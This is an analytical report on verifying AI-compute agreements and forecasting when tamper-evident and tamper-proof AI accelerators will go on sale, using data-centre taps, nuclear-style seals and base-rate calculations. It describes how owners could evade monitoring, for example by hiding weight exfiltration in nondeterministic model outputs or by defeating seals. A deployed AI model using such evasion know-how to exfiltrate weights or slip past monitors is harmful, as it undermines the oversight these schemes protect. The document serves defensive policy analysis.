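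Neither state has to trust the other's chips. Passive splitters divide the light in an optical fibre, so both sides receive the same message and can compare it with their own calculations. Both sides must still trust the people guarding the site and these simple splitters, which either side can examine in a laboratory. Guards or sensors continuously monitor who enters, which devices they touch, the cables to the splitters, and any suspicious radio or sound signals. Cankaya treats seals and PUFs as helpful extra layers, and doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee tamper protection against a highly capable state.

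The taps have the most detailed published design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford, April 2026) describes a gateway that would record all traffic entering and leaving a cluster. Ordinary network traffic can carry hidden messages, for example in unused fields or in the timing of packets, so the gateway would overwrite those fields and send packets on a fixed schedule. Where it needs random numbers, each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two so that neither side could choose the result.

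The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Rerunning a model can give slightly different results, so the checkers have to tolerate small deviations, which an owner could use to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the owner could send out 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would remove most of this leak, and some developers can already do so under fixed conditions. An owner could leak only about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures.

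Nobody has yet demonstrated the gateway in hardware. A simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. An earlier research device did similar filtering at 100 gigabits per second, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. But their design assumes that no hidden cable or radio bypasses the gateway, and they leave the problem of ruling these out to others.

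The wider MIRI system also still needs mass-producible power-line filters, a secure way to install and power the taps, and a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch is cheating or a fault. Cankaya wants deployment to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more cautious about a similar combination of special-purpose hardware and a jointly verified data centre. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

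These designs move much of the need for tamper protection from the accelerators to the taps. A tap is small, produces far less heat than a GPU, and has only a signing key to erase. That makes it much more like an HSM, so existing tamper-responsive enclosures would suit it better than they would a GPU.

### Seals and cameras from nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors sites whose owners may want to cheat. Its inspectors put seals on containers and equipment, and check at the next visit whether anyone has opened them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists the agency's other methods: cameras and motion detectors, environmental samples, satellite images, and accounts of all declared nuclear material. The agency uncovered discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and undeclared Iranian facilities in the early 2000s.

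A data centre could use seals on its racks and taps, with cameras watching them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests tamper-evident cameras, which inspectors would check on site, to show whether anyone had altered or removed chips. Other parts of the nuclear system are harder to copy. Nuclear work can leave traces in dust or soil, but removing a GPU leaves nothing similar.

Security researchers have defeated some seals without leaving signs that an inspector would notice. Defenders of seals reply that tampering with thousands of devices unseen is much harder than tampering with one. Suppose an owner alters 1% of the devices, and an inspector recognises only one altered device in ten. Each random check has a 0.1% chance of exposing the owner. The owner would have a 74% chance of escaping detection after 300 checks, but only a 5% chance after 3,000. A seal this poor is therefore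 still useful, though it needs ten times as many checks as a perfect one.

Project Rainier, a data centre in Indiana, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). At five minutes each, one inspector could check 3,000 of them in about six working weeks, which is manageable for a large site.

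The calculation assumes that every altered device has an independent chance of exposing the owner. An owner who practised on spare seals in private might find a method that works every time, in which case more checks would not help. The reply is also weaker for the taps, because a few taps can monitor thousands of accelerators and an attacker would have to alter only those few. The MIRI system therefore adds constant guarding and duplicate devices from different suppliers.

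Inspectors also have to be sure they are looking at the real hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers after shipping the real ones to China, and that one defendant impersonated an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test that equipment works and to examine the labels for tampering.

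They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but too expensive for routine use. Video inspections are cheaper, but an owner could stage them or use AI to generate the footage. Another option is to tell an owner to return particular chips at short notice. Inspectors could then open a few of them in a laboratory, which they can't do during a visit to a working data centre.

### Where a guarded building is no substitute

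| Situation | Can guards and inspectors replace a tamper-responsive accelerator? |
|---|---|
| A developer runs its own model in its own building | Largely, if it can accept limits like those in RAND's design |
| A developer licenses its model to a bank that keeps the server | No, because the bank controls the room |
| Rival states admit each other's inspectors | Largely, for checking how the chips are used, once someone has built the missing equipment |
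| A buyer abroad resells chips to smugglers | No, because the chips leave the building |
| A government expels the inspectors | No, because it keeps working chips |

The developer in the first row is the most likely early customer for protected accelerators, but it is also the buyer best able to guard a building instead. Guarded data centres therefore weaken the strongest source of demand, which is a reason to forecast a later commercial arrival.

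Guarded data centres don't entirely remove the demand for tamper-proof hardware. Gekker and colleagues argue that a purpose-built device for guarding weights could be simpler than a GPU, which would make it easier to prove that the device works as designed. A developer that wanted to run a model in ordinary data centres around the world might also prefer such a device to RAND's restrictions.

Getting inspectors into the building may be harder than equipping them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that countries did not agree on the IAEA's inspection model until the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency's founding. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest computing clusters and protecting trade secrets. An owner could then move forbidden work to smaller sites. Inspectors would also struggle to find a well-hidden data centre, such as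 one underwater.

Guards can also lose control of a site. Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, according to Help Net Security. A drone can't steal model weights, but an attack that forces the staff to evacuate would leave the chips with only their own protection.

### Tamper evidence or tamper response

Ansari bases the case for tamper evidence on the resources of different attackers. Companies that want to avoid a rule will mostly attack firmware and licence checks, and existing security features can make those attacks difficult. Well-funded criminal groups could also measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage, but only on selected chips. A state could rewire a chip with an ion beam, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one by one. A state's better option is to insert a hidden flaw during design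 or manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run.

On this view, protection against companies and criminals has to make cheating more expensive than complying. Against states, it only has to leave evidence that inspectors can find by visiting the site, cutting open sample chips or comparing the chips with a registry. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but not flexHEG-style enclosures that erase secrets or blow fuses.

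The argument is convincing for a limit on computing, because an owner would have to alter many chips to evade it on a large scale. It is much less convincing for model weights, because a state could copy them after opening a single server. Gekker and colleagues warn that the thief could then remove the model's safeguards and distribute it widely. Accelerators that hold such secrets therefore still need tamper response, even if tamper evidence is enough for most other chips covered by an agreement.

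Neither standard is enough on its own when a government leaves an agreement. The government could keep running its accelerators without opening them, so tamper sensors would have nothing to detect. Stopping the accelerators would also require licences that expire and are protected by tamper response. Ansari expects many countries to reject that kind of remote control, and points out that the IAEA can't remotely disable a member's nuclear facilities either.

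## Published estimates of when the hardware will arrive

Published estimates for protected AI accelerators range from three months to twelve years, mostly because they are for different milestones. The shortest is for a firmware change to existing chips, and the longest is for protected chips to replace the old ones in major data centres. Few cover when the first protected accelerator will be available for anyone to order, which is what matters most to a buyer.

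### What the estimates count

The fastest proposals involve no new hardware. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes firmware that would stop an accelerator unless it regularly received a licence, but would add no physical protection. Petrie roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. The firmware would probably be simpler to develop than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, because it wouldn't have to distinguish one kind of computing from another.

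Sensors inside a chip take longer because the maker has to add them before tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory. Requests made after that have to wait for a later chip, so Thiergart and colleagues want AI developers to write tamper protection into their purchase contracts early.

The most detailed forecast is Alvin Ånestrand's essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, which probably dates from around the start of 2026, since it counts its timelines from "early 2026" and mentions the optional location feature that Nvidia announced in December 2025.

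| Source | What it estimates | When the clock starts | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, 2024 | Robust firmware for licences | Start of work | 6 months | The chips can accept the change |
| CNAS, January 2024 | Adequate hardware security for controls on the chip | Leading firms start work | 18 months to 4 years | Those firms make a serious effort |
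| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, November 2024 | One flexHEG design, built and tested | Start of work | Under 2 years | Strong political will |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | A tamper-evident enclosure that data centres could use | Start of a project | 1–3 years | Existing seals, locks and cameras are adaptable |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | Deployment of flexHEG by firmware or retrofit | Start of a project | 2–4 years | Integration is easy |
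| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | Chips with built-in flexHEG displace others in frontier AI | A chip maker starts work | 3.7–7.9 years | Computing power keeps growing at its recent rate |
| Ansari, April 2026 | Wide use of meters that count a chip's operations | Start of research and development | 5.5–8 years | CNAS's figures are right |
| Ånestrand, about early 2026 | Wide use of fully tamper-proof accelerators | Early 2026 | 6–12 years | Substantial funding and help from chip makers |
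| Ånestrand, about early 2026 | Tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware on sale | Not applicable | About 50% before 2030 | Governments probably take an interest |

Only the last row is a forecast of what will happen. The others estimate how long the work would take if somebody did it, and most of them count from a decision that a chip maker or funder has not yet made.

### What CNAS's figures cover

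CNAS estimates that hardening AI chips would take leading firms 18 months to four years of technical effort. It says the main challenge is physical security, especially tamper evidence and tamper-proofing, and that much of the other technology is already in use.

Ånestrand cites a much longer estimate from the same report, four to eight years for full tamper-proofing. The essay describes a CNAS table that gives separate times for minimal and ideal solutions under each threat model, so the two estimates probably refer to different standards. The shorter one would cover security that is good enough for many uses, and the longer one chips that can withstand attack by a state. CNAS's summary makes this difference less clear by mentioning tamper-proofing alongside the shorter estimate. The estimate of 18 months to four years is the better guide to when a first tamper-evident accelerator will arrive,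 and four to eight years is better for one that an export-control agency could leave in a hostile country.

Ansari also relies on CNAS, and attributes to it a further four years for sufficiently wide deployment. Adding that to the development time gives 5.5 to 8 years. Ånestrand's eight years covers development alone, so the match with Ansari's upper figure is a coincidence. The two figures also aren't independent evidence, because both come from CNAS.

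Ansari's own readiness ratings cover 20 mechanisms. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records and rough monitoring of power use as deployable now. Meters on the chip are rated as requiring research and development, which means they are plausible but lack a working prototype. The ratings show which mechanisms are furthest behind, but not when they will be ready.

CNAS also assumes that chip makers do the work themselves. Nearly three years later, neither Nvidia nor AMD has announced a tamper-evident data-centre accelerator, and most of the public work on enclosures has come from universities and small companies. Ånestrand subtracts about a year from the longer CNAS range to reflect this progress, but is very unsure about the adjustment, partly because the start-ups publish little about how secure their products are. Ånestrand also concedes that a chip maker building protection into its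 own design might have to start from the beginning, in which case the year should be added back.

### How long old chips remain important

Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years by adding two periods. They allow one to four years to change all the leading accelerator designs, and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful for frontier AI development. The first period is a rough guess because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, although some sources say a major change takes three years from design to rollout.

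The shortest and longest totals are the sums of the two lowest figures and the two highest figures, respectively. If every value within each range were equally likely and the two periods were independent, the total would have a 90% chance of being between 4.3 and 7.3 years.

The second period depends on how fast the stock of computing power grows. Petrie and Aarne use Epoch AI's data, which show Nvidia's installed computing power doubling every 10 months, or growing about 2.3-fold a year. Suppose that every chip sold after a certain date is protected and owners keep all their old ones. After *t* years, the old chips' share of total computing power is

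*s* = 1 / *g*ᵗ,

where *g* is the yearly growth factor. At 2.3-fold growth, the share falls to about 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. Nobody has to scrap the old chips, because the new ones soon outweigh them.

Petrie and Aarne warn that slower growth would lengthen the wait. At 1.65-fold growth, the old chips would take about 4.5 to 6.5 years to fall to the same shares, and the whole estimate would become 5.5 to 10.5 years. The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years therefore depends on the AI building boom continuing.

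Ånestrand uses the 1.65-fold rate, from a computing forecast for the scenario *AI 2027*, to ask how soon makers could produce as much new computing power as already exists. The answer is the time the stock takes to double:

ln 2 / ln 1.65 ≈ 1.38 years.

The essay reaches this result through a longer equation, which assumes that data centres mostly use chips from the previous four years. The four years cancel out, so assuming two or three years would give the same answer.

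Replacing all existing chips in 1.38 years would require every new chip to take the place of an old one. AI companies' computing power would not grow during that time, which they would strongly resist. If they kept their old chips running instead, half of all computing power would still be unprotected after 1.38 years, about 22% after three years, and about 8% after five.

Ånestrand allows three to five years for replacement because adding protection could slow production, makers might not all switch at once, and delivery and installation take time. A government that concentrated on the largest data centres could move faster.

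Whether 8% is low enough depends on the agreement. If the world's computing power equalled that of 10 million current accelerators, the unprotected 8% would equal 800,000 of them, well above the roughly 471,000 at Project Rainier. Parties to a treaty would still need to know where the unprotected chips were.

### A 50% chance before 2030

Ånestrand gives about a 50% chance that "fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware" will be commercially available before 2030. The forecast combines three judgements:

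- There is a 60% chance of a significant governance initiative by 2030.
- If there is one, there is a 70% chance that the hardware goes on sale in time.
- If there isn't, commercial demand alone has a 15% chance of producing it.

The total is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48.

Seven-eighths of the 48% forecast comes from the governance route, so the forecast depends mainly on what governments do. If the chance of an initiative fell from 60% to 30%, the forecast would fall to about 32%, and with no initiative it would be 15%.

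The 60% covers a wide range of actions, including domestic regulation, international agreements and mere preparation by allied countries. The essay also estimates four kinds of government action separately:

| Government action | Deadline | Ånestrand's estimate | Does it need tamper protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US location checks for exported chips | Before 2028 | 50% | No |
| EU rules requiring hardware checks | Before 2029 | 25% | Not necessarily, since firmware could be enough |
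| Coordination among allied chip-producing countries | By 2030 | 35% | Yes, by definition |
| A US–China AI treaty that involves hardware checks | By 2030 | 15% | Probably, but it might only promise to develop them |

Only the allied coordination explicitly aims at tamper-evident or tamper-proof hardware. Using its 35% instead of 60% lowers the forecast from 50% to about 34%. That is probably a little too low, because a treaty or a strict EU rule could also create demand, but the drop shows how much the 50% depends on counting initiatives that software could satisfy.

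The 70% looks high next to the essay's own timelines, and Ånestrand admits that the essay's probabilities feel somewhat high compared with them. With good funding and help from chip makers, he expects fully tamper-proof chips to take three to seven years from early 2026, plus about a year beforehand for governments to draft a policy. Most of that range falls after the deadline. Tamper-evident hardware has a better chance, because Ånestrand estimates it would take only one to four years. But an initiative that began in 2029 would count towards the 60% and leave almost no time to build anything. Halving the 70% to 35% would reduce the forecast to 27%.

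The 15% for commercial demand is more contentious. Ånestrand lists several possible customers, including AI companies worried about theft, businesses that handle confidential data, and insurers that want evidence of good security. The essay counters that chip makers would already have invested more if this demand were strong. Petrie and Aarne were more optimistic. They expected companies to develop tamper resistance anyway to protect model weights, so their roadmap gives it a lower priority than tamper evidence.

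AMD's Versal TR is some evidence for Petrie and Aarne's view, since AMD developed it without being required to by an AI law. But it isn't suited to leading models, and Ånestrand's low figure still looks more realistic for large data-centre accelerators.

### The prediction market

Ånestrand also created a market, *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?*, on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. In May 2026, the market's probability of commercial availability before 2030 was 50%, the same as the essay's forecast.

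This market adds almost no independent evidence. It had three traders, and its description refers them to Ånestrand's essay for context. The price for allied coordination was also exactly 50%, so either price may be a starting value that nobody had changed.

The market's rules mostly repeat the question without defining "fully", "AI hardware" or "commercially available", and Ånestrand will decide the outcome by personal judgement. If AMD keeps to its schedule, Versal TR will be in production in 2028, well before the deadline. A lenient judge could count it as tamper-proof AI hardware, but a strict one would reject it because AMD says the chip is not tamper-proof. Traders could therefore disagree about the price because they expect different rulings, even if they agree about which products will be released.

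The essay uses Metaculus, another forecasting site, only as the starting point for Ånestrand's treaty estimate. Metaculus forecast a 19% chance of a treaty between the United States and China, and that forecast does not cover the hardware.

### What events have already tested

Some of the estimates are old enough to compare with what happened. Petrie estimated that licensing firmware would take six months to develop, so it would have been ready in 2024 if a chip maker had started at once. In December 2025, Nvidia was still saying that its GPUs had no kill switches. Petrie may well have been right about the engineering, but Nvidia had no reason to develop the firmware. A short development time is therefore weak evidence of early arrival when the maker doesn't want the product.

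*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Two years have since passed without a complete prototype, and flexHEG's backers have also missed their own targets. The estimate assumed strong political will, but the project received only a few million dollars, so the delay shows that the assumption was unrealistic without refuting the estimate itself.

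Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that a tamper-evident enclosure would take one to three years. If work began then, it would finish between April 2026 and April 2028. The earlier date has passed and TamperSec's product appears to be still in development, but the later date remains possible.

Apparently, no maker has started developing accelerators with built-in protection. Counting 3.7 to 7.9 years from April 2025 would give an arrival date between the end of 2028 and early 2033. If a maker started in December 2026 instead, the range would be August 2030 to late 2034.

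The biggest change since Ånestrand's forecast is that the final package of the annual US defence bill included a version of the location-check measure by early December 2026. Ånestrand considered four routes to a US requirement before 2028, with chances of about 10%, 5%, 20% and 20%. An addition to the defence bill was one of the 20% routes. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 45%, which Ånestrand rounded up to 50%. Manifold's price of 34% from May is clearly out of date. However, the measure also lets exporters use "inventory monitoring", so even the question of whether the US requires location checks could be hard to settle.

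If the bill becomes law, the chance of a governance initiative in Ånestrand's formula arguably rises from 60% to 100%, but the 70% in the second step would have to fall. Exporters can probably comply with software, so the law would do much less for physical protection than the formula assumes. Raising only the first number would give a 70% chance of tamper-evident or tamper-proof hardware before 2030, which is probably too high.

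Ånestrand also assumes fairly normal circumstances and suggests that advanced AI could shorten the timelines by speeding up technical work. AI would probably help most with designing circuits, searching for flaws and checking firmware, and less with manufacturing and the long tests needed to measure false alarms. Ånestrand adds that rapid AI progress could also increase international tension, which might delay the agreements that most of the forecast depends on.

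## How to forecast commercial arrival

To make a useful forecast of when protected AI accelerators will go on sale, an analyst starts with a narrow question, looks up how long comparable products took, and expresses each assumption as a number that readers can dispute. The analyst then adjusts for factors missing from those past cases and specifies in advance which news should change the forecast.

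### Questions with a clear answer

A good question names the product, the evidence that will settle it and a deadline, so that people who disagree about the future can still agree about the outcome. These four run from the easiest milestone to the hardest:

| Milestone | What a buyer must be able to order and receive | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | An AI accelerator that signs a report on its firmware for a remote party to check | Reached in February 2024 |
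| Sensors in the package | A chip with AI engines and sensors that detect someone penetrating or removing a layer across one face of the die | Not reached, but AMD plans production in the first half of 2028 |
| Tested enclosure | A data-centre accelerator server in a tamper-evident enclosure, with a published test by a laboratory independent of the seller | Not reached |
| Certified tamper response | A data-centre accelerator with a FIPS 140 Level 4 certificate, or an equivalent, that covers the computing die and any unencrypted memory | Not reached |

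Small changes in a question's wording can move the forecast date by years. If the question about sensors in the package used only the term "tamper sensors", the answer would already be yes, because AMD's ordinary Versal chips have voltage and temperature alarms and monitor their debugging ports, as TechRadar notes. The question therefore has to specify sensors that cover a face of the die.

Forecasters also need to check what a certificate covers. Private Machines' ENFORCER has a server board inside a Level 4 enclosure, but the certificate excludes the board. A company could put a GPU in such an enclosure and truthfully advertise a Level 4 product even though no laboratory had tested the protection with the GPU running.

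The definition of "data-centre accelerator" needs a minimum performance, such as a total processing performance of 8,000, about half an H100's score. The largest Versal TR chip would score about 1,500, so it could resolve the question about sensors but not the one about certified tamper response.

"On sale" should mean delivered to a customer who is neither an investor in the product nor a development partner. The question's writer should also name a judge and specify how the question will be resolved if a certification scheme changes, as happened in September 2026 when NIST retired the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates.

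### Why "tamper-proof" needs a stand-in

A forecasting question about whether an accelerator is "tamper-proof" can never resolve to yes, because however many attacks fail, a later one could succeed and prove that the chip isn't tamper-proof.

The answer could also change after the deadline, since a chip that withstood every realistic attacker in 2028 might not do so in 2031. O'Gara and colleagues point out that scanning electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper, and that the tools chip factories use to diagnose faults also help attackers.

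A workable forecasting question specifies the attacker, the budget and the date. For example, it could be whether, by a set date, an independent team with $5 million, a year and 20 sample units has tried and failed to extract the chip's key and published the result. Combined with a Level 4 certificate, that result would be reasonable evidence that the chip can resist smugglers and most companies. It would be much weaker evidence of resistance to an intelligence service, which might have a larger budget and would not publish its results.

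The tested enclosure is the closest of the four milestones to the tamper-evident standard that Ansari prefers. A forecaster who treats the enclosure as a substitute for "tamper-proof" should say so, because it could arrive years before an accelerator with certified tamper response.

### How long similar products took

A base rate, the record of similar cases, gives a forecast a starting point that doesn't depend on how promising the new technology looks. Tamper-evident and tamper-proof accelerators have few close precedents, and several of their end dates are still only planned.

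| Product | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758 security card | Published research design, 1987 | Level 4 validation, by October 1999 | Up to 12 years |
| Shield for the back of a chip | CEA-Leti's tests, June 2017 | Planned Versal TR production, first half of 2028 | About 11 years |
| Nvidia's confidential computing | Hardware announcement | General release of the protected mode | 17 months to about 2 years |
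| Versal TR | Announcement, November 2026 | Planned production, first half of 2028 | 14–20 months |
| Versal RF, for radio equipment | Announcement, December 2024 | Planned volume production, first half of 2027 | 25–31 months |
| Space-grade Versal | Early-access samples, October 2026 | Planned flight-qualified parts, second half of 2027 | 9–15 months |

*AMD Versal RF Series adaptive SoCs target 6G wireless* (CNX Software, 2024) gives the Versal RF schedule and a target of the end of 2025 for samples. The space-grade chip is a useful comparison because AMD changed the package but kept the pins compatible with existing versions. Even so, AMD expects qualified parts 9 to 15 months after the first samples, according to the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp (2026).

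The first two rows differ greatly from the rest because the intervals start at different points. Published research took more than a decade to become a protected product, while an announced product usually needs one to two and a half years. Neither period can be used directly to forecast certified tamper response, because the research already exists and no maker has announced a product. The forecast also needs the time from a maker's private decision to the first sale, which neither period measures.

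The closest guide is the three years that Petrie and Aarne cite for a major Nvidia redesign. An enclosure around an existing server could take less time and a new package with a certificate could take longer, so two to five years is a reasonable starting assumption.

Every product in the table has reached the market or has a maker committed to it. The table leaves out abandoned prototypes, so it shows how long success takes but not how often it happens. FlexHEG's backers, for example, missed their target of complete prototypes by the end of 2025.

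The record of past technology forecasts gives another reason for caution. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), Fye and coworkers found in 2013 that 38% to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead were successful, compared with 14% of longer-term forecasts. Albright's 2002 review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found that about 80% of those on computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field.

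Albright's result is only partly reassuring because, although accelerators are computing hardware, the arrival of protected ones also depends on laws, certification and what customers will pay for. The success rates depend on how much error the reviewers allowed, so a forecaster can't use them as a correction factor. They do support giving a probability for each of several dates instead of naming one year.

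History also offers a rough estimate of how often a maker might start such a project. CNAS called for more secure AI chips in January 2024, and in almost three years no maker has announced a tamper-responsive data-centre accelerator. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for events with little history, gives the chance of a start in the next year as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

where *s* is the number of years with a start and *n* the number of years observed. With no starts in three years, the result is 1/5, or 20%. Counting about five years, from the H100's announcement in 2022, it is 1/7, or 14%. A figure of 25% is somewhat higher, which allows for AMD's new shield and the recent pressure over smuggling.

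### A worked calculation for certified tamper response

Suppose, for illustration, that no maker has begun a suitable programme and that, from January 2027, there is a 25% chance each year that one will. Suppose also that the first sale comes two to five years after the programme begins, with every delay in that range equally likely.

The chance that the first programme begins in 2027 is 25%. The chance that it begins in 2028 is 0.75 × 0.25, or 18.8%, because a programme starting that year is the first only if none began in 2027. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each later year gives 14.1% for 2029 and 10.5% for 2030.

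If *u* years remain before the deadline when the programme begins, the chance of a sale in time is

(*u* − 2) / 3,

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. A programme that begins in the middle of 2027 has 2.5 years until the end of 2029, so its chance is 0.5 / 3, or 17%. By the end of 2032 it has had 5.5 years, which is longer than the longest delay, so its chance is 100%.

| Programme begins in the middle of | Chance | Sale by end of 2029, if it begins then | Adds to 2029 forecast | Sale by end of 2032, if it begins then | Adds to 2032 forecast |
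|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25.0% | 17% | 4.2% | 100% | 25.0% |
| 2028 | 18.8% | 0% | 0% | 83% | 15.6% |
| 2029 | 14.1% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 7.0% |
| 2030 | 10.5% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 1.8% |
| Total | | | 4.2% | | 49.4% |

Programmes that begin in mid-2031 or later are too late for either date. Spreading the starts evenly through each year, instead of placing them all at mid-year, changes the totals only slightly, to 4.4% and 49.8%. The forecast is therefore about 4% by the end of 2029 and 50% by the end of 2032.

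The picture changes if a programme is already under way. Counting the two to five years from January 2027, the chance of a sale is 33% by the end of 2029 and 100% by the end of 2032. If there is an even chance that such a programme exists, the forecast is the average of the two cases:

- By the end of 2029: 0.5 × 33% + 0.5 × 4% = 19%
- By the end of 2032: 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

Changing one input at a time shows which assumptions deserve the most research:

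| Assumption | By end of 2029 | By end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| No programme yet, 25% chance of a start each year, 2–5 years to sale | 4% | 50% |
| 10% chance of a start each year | 2% | 23% |
| 50% chance of a start each year | 9% | 79% |
| 1–3 years to sale | 24% | 68% |
| 4–8 years to sale | 0% | 12% |
| Programme already under way | 33% | 100% |

The forecast for 2029 depends mostly on whether somebody has already started a development programme and on the shortest possible development time. Doubling the yearly chance that a programme starts raises the 2029 probability by only five percentage points, because almost any programme that begins after 2027 will miss the deadline. Looking for hidden programmes is therefore more useful for this forecast. The yearly chance matters much more for 2032, so a forecaster interested in that date would do better to study what would persuade a maker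 to begin.

The 100% figure comes from assuming that every programme succeeds, which is too generous because companies cancel chips, customers lose interest, and sensors produce too many false alarms. If each programme has a 70% chance of reaching the market and nobody tries again after a failure, the even-odds forecast falls from 19% to 13% for 2029 and from 75% to 52% for 2032.

### Demand, substitutes and regulation

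Demand for some kind of control is growing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Business Today, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). Senators from both parties pressed him about smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

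Nvidia's remedies are a new compliance officer, a board committee on export controls, and its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. None of them changes the hardware, so the hearing is strong evidence of demand for ways to track chips but weak evidence of demand for ways to protect them from tampering.

Chip makers may have their own commercial reason to protect hardware from its owner. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. Nvidia's terms restrict that use, and each converted card may replace the sale of a more expensive one. A maker could respond with components that check each other's identity and don't work in new combinations. That would give it practice in this kind of protection, although a sealed accelerator would require much more.

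Guarded buildings and free tracking software are substitutes for a certified accelerator, so fewer buyers would pay for one in its first year.

A US rule on physical protection would raise the forecast for a tested enclosure more than the forecast for certified tamper response, because the Chip Security Act's clause against hindering a chip favours seals over self-disabling hardware.

Timing could weaken the political case for a rule. Ansari argues that governments can impose hardware controls only while a few companies dominate advanced chip manufacturing, and that this period is ending. Protected chips are estimated to take about as long to develop and deploy as the period lasts. If officials believed that rival manufacturers would arrive first, they would have less reason to fund protected chips.

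On balance, these factors don't justify a large change to the 25% yearly chance of a start. Demand has grown since CNAS's 2024 report, but cheaper ways to meet much of it have also appeared.

### Allowing for secret programmes

The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that nobody has started work. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, and Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of US government hardware-security projects with more advanced defences than any public product. A government device would not count as a commercial sale, but a contractor might later sell a version of it.

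A forecaster can put a number on this uncertainty. Start with even odds that a programme exists, and suppose that half of such programmes would have left some public trace by now, such as a job advertisement, a research paper or a module on a certification list. No clear trace of a tamper-responsive data-centre accelerator has appeared, so the chance that a programme exists falls to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3.

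If four programmes in five would have left a trace, the chance would be 17%. The higher figure is defensible because the sensors and bonding method in AMD's Versal TR must have taken considerable work before AMD announced them in November 2026, and AMD could already be adapting them for a larger chip.

### How much AI could speed up the work

AI is improving quickly at tasks that a computer can check. The length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR. The report measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and most of the tasks involve software.

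Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Todd's own forecast was that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 94% by September 2026.

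Researchers in an earlier survey made a larger error. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Applying the same correction to the arrival of a physical product would be a mistake. Todd also found that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. The worst underestimates concerned computer work with checkable answers. A tamper-responsive accelerator requires some of that work, but also factories, test laboratories and customers.

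The speed-up varies even within computer work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, working without human help, succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a weakness in AI's judgment, as METR's staff found none of the evaluations it designed for them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest.

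METR roughly estimates that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributes most of the increase to AI itself. Outsiders can't easily check the evidence because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. The estimate also concerns AI research at a company with unusually strong models, so a chip maker might gain less.

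In the table, stages done mainly on computers take half their original time. The original times are illustrative and add up to 3.5 years, the middle of the two-to-five-year range.

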